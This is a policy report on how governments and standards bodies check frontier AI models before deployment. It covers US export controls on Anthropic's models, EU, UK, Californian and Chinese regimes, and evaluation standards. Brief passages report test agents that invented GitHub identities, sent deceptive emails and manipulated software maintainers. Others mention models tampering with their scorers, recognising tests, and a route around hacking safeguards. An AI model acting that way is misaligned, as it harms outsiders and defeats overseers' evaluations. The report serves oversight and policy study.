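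Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking-related tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the government's action as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

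The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. It did so after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

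In this episode, the Commerce Department was reportedly worried about whether the safeguards would hold, whereas the June order's benchmark measures what a model can do. Every frontier model so far has had some jailbreaks, so judging the safeguards requires a pass mark, such as how much effort a successful attack must take. The government didn't publish one, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 failed a reasonable test in June or whether the repaired version passed one. A bank that ran its agent on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight, however good the bank's own safety case was, and would have had to fall back on a model such as Claude Opus 4.8.

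OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, was also delayed. The company had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it opened the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved a broad launch in July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these events made the programme voluntary "in name only", since any developer could see what had happened to Anthropic. The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that the government has this power without rules for using it. An administration could, for example, name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an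 election and refuse the other's. A separate legal fight with Anthropic at the time also makes the government's motives harder to judge.

The complaint extends beyond Trump's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours fast technological progress, also called the programme involuntary preapproval in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary licensing that takes effect after release, and noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Many of these critics would accept a power to stop a release if Congress set it out in law, with published criteria and a right to go to court.

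### The framework that the public can't read

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the order's deadline, according to an official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials discussed it with the leading developers on 4 August and decided not to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework only through people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies run the review, and developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.

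Testing this late can't prevent harm during training or earlier internal use, but the framework may limit internal use during the review. The model reportedly stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees have limited access to it. If that account is right, this is a rare case of a government check that restricts internal deployment.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which would leave the government with no review of the releases that are hardest to undo, including the Chinese models that worry it most. Small developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and that a few large companies are shaping the rules in private. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thinks the result may be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. Representative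 Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency to do this work in public.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but they could publish which models they test and who judges the results. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) asked for such details in August. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

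Semafor's less sinister explanation is that the government has no settled method to hide yet. That is plausible, since officials had only 60 days. They could finish quickly because they didn't need rival companies, foreign governments or the public to agree on the test.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

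On paper, the accord covers claims that the June order leaves out. The bank would benefit if an outsider confirmed that its supplier's monitors work and that the supplier had described its practices truthfully. The embedded evaluators who arrived at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn are one way to check this. The accord contains less about security against theft, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that customers receive the version that testers examined.

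The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation adopted in response to an alarming run of safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the accord acknowledges that laws might follow. For now, an outside auditor who finds a broken monitor can inform the board but has no regulator to report to.

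### California checks what developers say

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. Each developer chooses its own tests and pass marks, and no official approves the model.

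The state instead relies on disclosure. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

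*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they say about it. It therefore most directly checks the developer's account of its own practices. If the bank's supplier states that it tests every model before staff use it, and an employee shows the attorney general that it skipped two, the state could act against the false statement. A vaguer promise might give the state nothing to enforce. The law also requires a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but it doesn't require outsiders to test that security by trying to steal them.

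Even supporters of the law see gaps in it. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to making the law work, concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Critics who want models approved before release can add that a company could satisfy the law by truthfully reporting that its model is dangerous. The maximum penalty is also small for companies that raise billions of dollars.

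Developers' main complaint is that each state may write its own law. New York and Illinois already have similar frameworks. OpenAI proposes turning such laws into a single federal law that would override the states' laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes this as "reverse federalism", combined with a stronger federal testing centre. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise that the work requires. That is a good argument for federal testing of biological and hacking abilities, but a weaker one for stopping a state from punishing false statements.

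### The European Union can act after release

The EU's AI Act has the broadest legal reach of the five. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold and evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

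The Act doesn't specify the tests. A code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply until formal standards exist. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer writes a safety framework, which sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, though the developer sometimes gets up to 15 more working days.

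The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can't find suitable ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. It gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation. That is close to the American 30 calendar days, but here the developer appoints the evaluators who get that time.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

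As written, the rules of this regime touch all seven claims. The risk of loss of control covers both a model's propensities and people's ability to supervise it, and developers have to update their reports when a model changes enough to undermine them. But the developer makes the first judgment on almost everything, including what counts as a pass. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the bank's Paris branch can use the model, so a false pass may be discovered only afterwards. The rules may not apply at all to a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

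Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign can still comply with the Act, but it has to show the Commission by other means that it meets its duties. Critics who wanted a stricter code included members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act. In March 2025 they objected to a draft that made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code requires developers to assess four risks, but leaves much of the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to their judgement.

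### Britain tests by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no fixed list of models it must test and no legal deadline. Developers decide what to share and when. In return for sharing, they get some of the most experienced government testers, who examine models' hacking and biological abilities, attack their safeguards and study whether people can still oversee advanced models. AISI's practical work therefore covers the claims about capabilities, safeguards, propensities and monitoring. It publishes some of its methods and results and gives developers other findings privately.

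But AISI still relies on developers' goodwill for access to models, and it can't stop a release. Nearly all the models it most wants to test are American, so it would lose much of its work if an American framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Companies have objected to repeating the process in every country. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, complained about having to go through burdensome procedures in each jurisdiction and said that the company's main relationship was with the American institute. The two institutes have tested models together since 2024, which partly addresses the objection.

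The summer's testing incident gave companies, and everyone else, another reason for concern. Nolan reports that AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents invented GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards to see their full abilities. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Any government that gains the power to demand models will need such controls too.

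### China's exam

Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. The rule covers only services offered to the public, so the bank could use an agent inside its Shanghai office without filing.

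*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document published in early 2024, sets out the exam. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five categories. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

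The company writes its own questions, or has a specialist firm do so, and must meet these marks:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

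Inspectors also sample the training data. People read 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company files its results, and officials then ask the service their own questions.

An exam like this measures an average well. If testers draw 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank, a service that answers 88% of the bank acceptably has about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% mark, and one that answers 92% has about a 99% chance. Two laboratories using the same questions and graders should usually agree on who passes. The limit on refusals is also sensible, because without it a company could pass by making its service refuse everything. The limit also quantifies false alarms, which none of the other four regimes does.

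But a service can score well overall while failing every question on one subject. The document requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on one risk, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A service that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. The test of refusals needs only 20 questions on each of those risks, so a sample of 300 would include about 12 on the same risk. A service that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have refused 96%, and would usually pass.

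The exam is also far too small to rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 1,000 questions shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 330, and the pass mark allows 100 failures. Adding questions would not fix the exam's other omissions. The questions test what a service says, but the bank's agent can move money without saying anything objectionable. The pass marks don't measure how well a model hacks, whether it behaves differently when it recognises an exam, or how well the company protects the weights. The regime tests the claim about safeguards, but only for subjects the Chinese government chose. It also tests part of the claim about the version on sale, because officials question the service itself.

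Published pass marks haven't made China's process predictable. In 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons, and that the process took months of guessing and adjusting. Critics abroad object that much of the exam measures political obedience. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that the US government could move in the same direction, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand changes to what its model says. A numerical test doesn't prevent such demands, but it makes them easier to see, at least where the government publishes the list of subjects tested.

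### The five regimes compared

| | United States (federal) | California | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models that developers volunteer; reportedly only closed ones under the August framework | Models trained with over 10^26 operations | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Models that developers choose to share | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion |
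| Subject of the check | Hacking, biological and chemical abilities | The developer's disclosures about catastrophic risk | Four named risks, plus security and incident reporting | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, propensities and oversight | Answers and refusals across 31 content risks |
| Time for testers | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None set | 20 working days given as an example | No legal minimum; tests take days to several weeks | None set; the process can take months |
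| Judge | NSA director decides which models are covered; several agencies review them | The developer, with the state checking its statements | The developer first, then the Commission | AISI reports; the developer decides | The company first, then the internet regulator |
| Power to block a release | None under the order, but the government has used export controls and pressure | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | None | Yes |
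| Published | The order and the accord, but not the framework or most results | Frameworks and reports on new models | The rules and the code; summaries of developers' reports where needed | Some methods and results | The pass marks and a list of approved services |
| Claims reached | Capabilities; safeguards in the export-control case; monitoring and company practices only through the accord | Company practices, with disclosures about security | All seven on paper, mostly through the developer's own evidence | Capabilities, safeguards, propensities and monitoring | Safeguards for listed content; part of the version on sale |

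## Which technical standards could a check rest on?

A company in China can look up the score its service needs, but a bank in London has no equivalent score to require from its supplier. The bank would like to write "tested to standard X" into the contract and leave the details to specialists, as a builder does when ordering a fire door.

A technical standard is a published, agreed document on how to build, test or manage something. Fire doors, for example, involve three kinds. A management standard covers how the factory is run, including who is responsible for quality and what records they keep. A test standard covers how a laboratory mounts the door in a furnace, how fast it raises the temperature and what it measures. A pass mark sets how long the door must hold back the fire, such as 30 minutes. The builder needs all three, because a well-run factory can still make a door that burns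 through in ten minutes, and a test result can't show whether a door is good enough until someone decides how long people need to get out.

For the bank's agent, a management standard might require the supplier to put a named person in charge of testing each model. A test standard might explain how to build the 3,000 tasks and count the violations, and the pass mark might be fewer than one violation in 1,000 tasks. Most existing AI standards deal with management.

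### Standards for running the organisation

The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

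The bank can't use such a certificate to learn how a particular model behaves. Each company decides for itself how much risk to accept. One supplier might tolerate an agent that breaks a rule once in 100 tasks and another might allow at most once in a million, and both could be certified.

Good management still matters, because a lapse such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters can invalidate a good test result. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, and most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on these.

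According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk management standards for AI also predate frontier models and address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. A company that sells software for spotting cracked machine parts can list its uses and assess each one, but the supplier of a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will do with it.

### Instructions for running a test

NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Following the guide is voluntary, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

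An international network of government institutes then built on the draft. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 and completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul that the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The best-practice document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

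Suppose an evaluator wants to know how good a model is at finding flaws in payment software and has 500 written questions on the subject. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes the steps in order.

The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and what it should measure. "Finding flaws" might include both spotting an error in code and explaining how an attacker would exploit it. Those are different skills, so the evaluator should measure them separately. The evaluator should also list what the test leaves out, such as breaking into a system.

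Next, the evaluator checks that the 500 questions suit the purpose by reading some of them and considering whether they are too easy to separate strong models from one another. The model being tested may also have seen the questions in training, which would inflate its score. If another AI model grades the answers, people should grade a representative sample to see whether their grades match that model's.

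The evaluator then adjusts the prompts and settings to get the model's best performance. The network calls doing this on the same questions that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes", and recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups. With 500 questions, the evaluator might use 5 for first experiments, 370 for tuning and 125 for the final score, which fits the suggested shares of 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for scoring.

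The split makes the score less precise. If the model gets 60% right, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 125 questions and about 4 with all 500. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could tune on a much smaller share.

During the test, the evaluator starts with small runs to catch mistakes, asks each question several times and keeps full logs. The record should include the model version, how much reasoning the model was allowed, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers it ran on. Two companies can run the same model differently, so it may perform worse on one company's servers than on the other's.

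Finally, the evaluator looks for misleading results. A model may have found the answers online or tampered with the program that scores it. Its output may also mention that it was being tested, which the evaluator should report. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and the network treats measuring this as an unsolved research problem. The report should give a margin of error with each score.

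Two evaluators could follow all these steps and still get different scores because one allowed the model more reasoning or spent longer on the prompts. Their records would show a reader why the scores differ. A furnace test for doors goes further by fixing the conditions, so that two laboratories should get nearly the same result.

### What the test documents leave out

The network's document excludes red-teaming of safeguards, tests of a model's propensities, studies of how much a model helps people, and specialist assessments of professional skill. It also leaves tests of agents mostly to other guides. It therefore helps with only part of one of the bank's seven claims, the claim about dangerous capabilities. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a score, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a score of 60% is dangerous.

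NIST's draft does cover agents, though still through automated tests. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers offered NIST their findings on how reliable agents are. Reliability matters to the bank because an agent that handles 95% of invoices correctly may fail on a different 5% each day, and an average score wouldn't show this.

In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST compared ways of calculating uncertainty, using results from 22 frontier models on three public tests. It found that a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that can account for some questions being harder than others, often gives a more precise estimate than current techniques. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency has also started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with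 models that handle images as well as text.

### Five questions the institutes left open

The ten members agree on general principles. Evaluators should state their objective, make their work repeatable, check its quality and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. They should also consider other languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

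The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five questions that members and companies had raised but not settled. They asked whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm, and what evaluators should do first when money and time are short. They also asked how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model.

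Three institutes have since published their own recommendations. The French institute recommends starting with the decision a test will inform, then running quick tests to see whether deeper work is worthwhile. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Singapore's institute covers whole systems, and recommends testing them in realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

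The question about whole systems matters most to the bank because it is buying an agent with tools, filters and access to payments. Singapore's answer is useful advice from one institute, but the ten members have not adopted it as a common method. According to the AI Security Institute, the members will look at agents next.

### Britain's plan for standards during development

These test documents are mostly written for a model that already exists and is ready to test. On 12 October 2026, the British institute instead issued a statement on how developers build and handle models. The prime minister had promised in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

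The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. It says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and sets out the technical practices and controls the institute considers most urgent. This fits the events of the summer, when agents still in testing attacked outside targets.

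The institute plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Experts can update best practice as soon as they learn something, while a formal standard usually has to go through a committee again. Starting with best practice also lets companies find out which measures work before they become part of a formal standard.

The institute is not asking for power to impose requirements, so a developer can decline to follow a practice it dislikes. The institute also needs the developer's goodwill to get access to its models. Companies may therefore agree more readily to measures they already take than to ones that would slow them down.

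### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act already depends on standards that were not ready in time. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. If a company follows the official European standards for these requirements, regulators will presume that it complies.

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. The work required consensus among national delegations, companies and other groups with different interests. Their committee also couldn't adopt the existing international standards unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 centres on an organisation and its objectives, whereas the Act covers particular products and the risks they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

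In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to finish the standards by the end of 2026. They gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, and allowed drafts with enough support in consultation to skip the usual final vote. These steps save months but give people outside the small group less chance to object. The first draft to reach public consultation, also in October 2025, covered quality management, so it is again a standard for running an organisation.

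Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, some until as late as December 2027 and others until August 2028, because the standards and other support weren't ready. Companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what regulators would accept.

These standards would be of limited use for a frontier model even if they had arrived on time, because the Commission requested them for high-risk uses and developers of general-purpose models rely on the separate code of practice. The bank might need the standards if it used AI to approve loans, but probably not for an agent that pays invoices.

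### Proposals for a common pass mark

No agreed standard sets a pass mark for the dangerous abilities of a frontier model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government write one. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the levels within six months.

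The proposal is based on the American categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Inspectors can measure the amount of radioactive material that largely determines a nuclear facility's category, but an AI model's level would depend on tests whose results vary with the evaluator's skill and effort. Officials could probably define the levels in six months, but evaluators would still disagree about which level a model belongs in until they had a more exact test standard.

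Common measurements would be useful even if governments set different limits. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. If Britain and the United States measured a model's hacking ability the same way, a developer could run one test and each government could apply its own limit. Agreeing on a common limit may take a treaty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

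### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the new body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary.

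By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create an AI standards body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

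The companies first wanted federal oversight, but by the end of the month they reportedly planned to set up a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the plan involves no government oversight and that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Trump also preferred self-regulation. He told reporters on the day of the White House accord that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

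Speed is a good argument for the plan. Ten governments took 20 months to produce their first guide, which covers one type of test, and Europe's committees have worked for more than three years. Three companies could agree on a test much sooner. They also employ many of the people who know how to run one, and they could try it on models that outsiders haven't seen.

The danger is capture, where companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. The three members could choose a pass mark that their next models will meet, or require a process too expensive for smaller rivals. They could do either in good faith, since people tend to regard their own way of working as the sensible one. An independent board could reduce this risk if the companies couldn't dismiss its members or cut its budget after an unwelcome decision.

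Enforcement is a bigger weakness. FINRA has power because American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. An AI company that left the new authority could go on selling its models, and Meta might never join. Large customers could apply some pressure by buying only from members, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack would have no reason to choose a member.

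Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. The sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June makes that preference easier to understand. But standard-setters and auditors outside White House control can still depend on the AI companies.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thinks outside testing alone can't change how companies behave. In an interview for Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), she says it also needs, among other things, measurement standards, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix the problem. An industry body could supply the measurement standards. The duty would be more credible if a law imposed it, and Congress could give the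 body a role like FINRA's, under a federal agency.

Elon Musk has suggested that companies, including several from China, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, so they would need an agreed test even more than an independent evaluator does.

### What could go into a standard today

The parts of a pre-deployment check that are ready to standardize are mostly those that make its result understandable and repeatable. A standard could require developers to state their claims in a fixed form that names the weights, filters, tools and intended users covered. It could require evaluators to keep tuning questions separate from final test questions, record every setting and report a margin of error. For rare failures, it could require them to report the upper bound on the failure rate and the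 number of independent tests, since the arithmetic is well established.

Standards writers could also use ordinary engineering for other parts of the check. They could require a matching hash to show that the model on sale has the same weights that evaluators tested. They could require tests of a model's hacking ability to run on an isolated network, with an alarm that people monitor during the test. They could also borrow conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators from auditing, and guarantee evaluators the right to explain how redactions limit their conclusions, as Apollo has at OpenAI.

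A published standard should leave out the test questions. It can specify how many questions to use and how to choose them, while each evaluator keeps the questions private.

Other parts of a check are not ready to be standardised. Nobody has agreed how hard a red team must try, or shown how to measure a model's propensities when it recognises the test. A standard could require developers to report what they did and found in both areas, but if it fixed a method, evaluators might keep using a test after models had learned to get round it. A fixed method for monitoring a model's reasoning carries the same risk, because the next change in training could make the monitoring less informative.

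The bank can use some of this without waiting for a committee. It could require its supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, follow the network's document when testing capabilities, and supply the full test record with the hash of the weights. The bank would still have to design its own test of whether the agent switches off the log and decide how many violations to accept.

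## How long have other fields taken to agree on a check?

Ten governments took 20 months to write a guide to one kind of AI test, which is quick compared with other fields. After a 1962 law required proof that drugs work, American regulators took nearly eight years to define what counts as proof. A treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, passed their trials within a year of the virus's discovery, because regulators already knew how to test a vaccine.

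| Case | Work began | Method agreed | Took effect | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in aircraft | 2019 | Not yet; standard due 31 December 2026 | Not yet | Old standards assume that people write the software; many objections to the draft |
| Proof that drugs work (US) | 1962 | 1970 | 1970 | Thousands of drugs already on sale; lawsuits |
| Detection of nuclear tests | 1976 | 1996 | Treaty not in force; first station certified in 2000 | Cold War politics; limited technology; 44 named countries must ratify |
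| Encryption that resists quantum computers | 2016 | 2022 (first choices) | 2024 (first standards) | Years of public attempts to break the candidates |
| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020 | Trial methods decades old; US pass mark set in June 2020 | December 2020 | Waiting for enough infections in the trial |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Government experts first met in 1958 to discuss detecting nuclear tests, and cryptographers were working on quantum-resistant methods well before 2016.

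### Machine learning in aircraft

Engineers certify ordinary aircraft software by tracing its code to requirements that people wrote. This doesn't work for a neural network, because training produces the design and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. In 2019 two bodies that write aviation standards, SAE International and the European EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to deal with the problem. According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee first had to work out how and why the existing standards were inadequate. It published that analysis in 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024.

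The standard is still a draft. In 2025 EUROCAE listed a target date of 31 December 2025. By August of that year the committee was aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, reports that the first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee had to address these before a second ballot, which is one reason for the delay.

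The committee has spent seven years on the first edition, which covers only the easier part of the problem. It kept the scope narrow to limit the risk from a new technology. The edition applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them. It excludes information security, human factors, and any system whose failure could cause a crash. A frontier model would fall outside it, because developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second edition.

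Regulators also need rules of their own. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation.

### Proof that a drug works

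In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poison related to antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Companies did not have to show that a new drug worked until 1962, when Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies.

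Controlled studies were needed because a useless drug is hard to spot when some patients recover without treatment and others die whatever they take. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how the seller of Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, defended it in the 1930s with letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still let him keep selling it, because the law then required proof that he had meant to deceive.

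Researchers knew how to run a better test long before 1962. Just after the Second World War, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues in Britain had too little streptomycin to treat every tuberculosis patient. They chose at random who would get it, then compared those patients with the rest. American researchers had plenty of the drug and treated more patients, but according to Junod their data were less conclusive.

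The FDA's difficulty was applying the method to the roughly 4,000 approved drugs already on the market, along with thousands of copies. The law gave manufacturers two years to collect evidence, and the FDA then had expert panels review about 16,500 claims made for the approved drugs. In a 1973 opinion available on FindLaw, the Supreme Court noted that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs worked for everything their makers claimed.

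The FDA issued criteria for an adequate drug study in September 1969. A drug industry association sued, and a court threw the criteria out because the agency had not let the public comment first. The FDA issued a new version in May 1970, according to another ruling excerpted by vLex. It required a study to have a written plan, a sound way of choosing patients, steps to reduce bias and a comparison group. In 1973 the Supreme Court accepted that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker had no evidence of this kind.

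### Detecting nuclear tests

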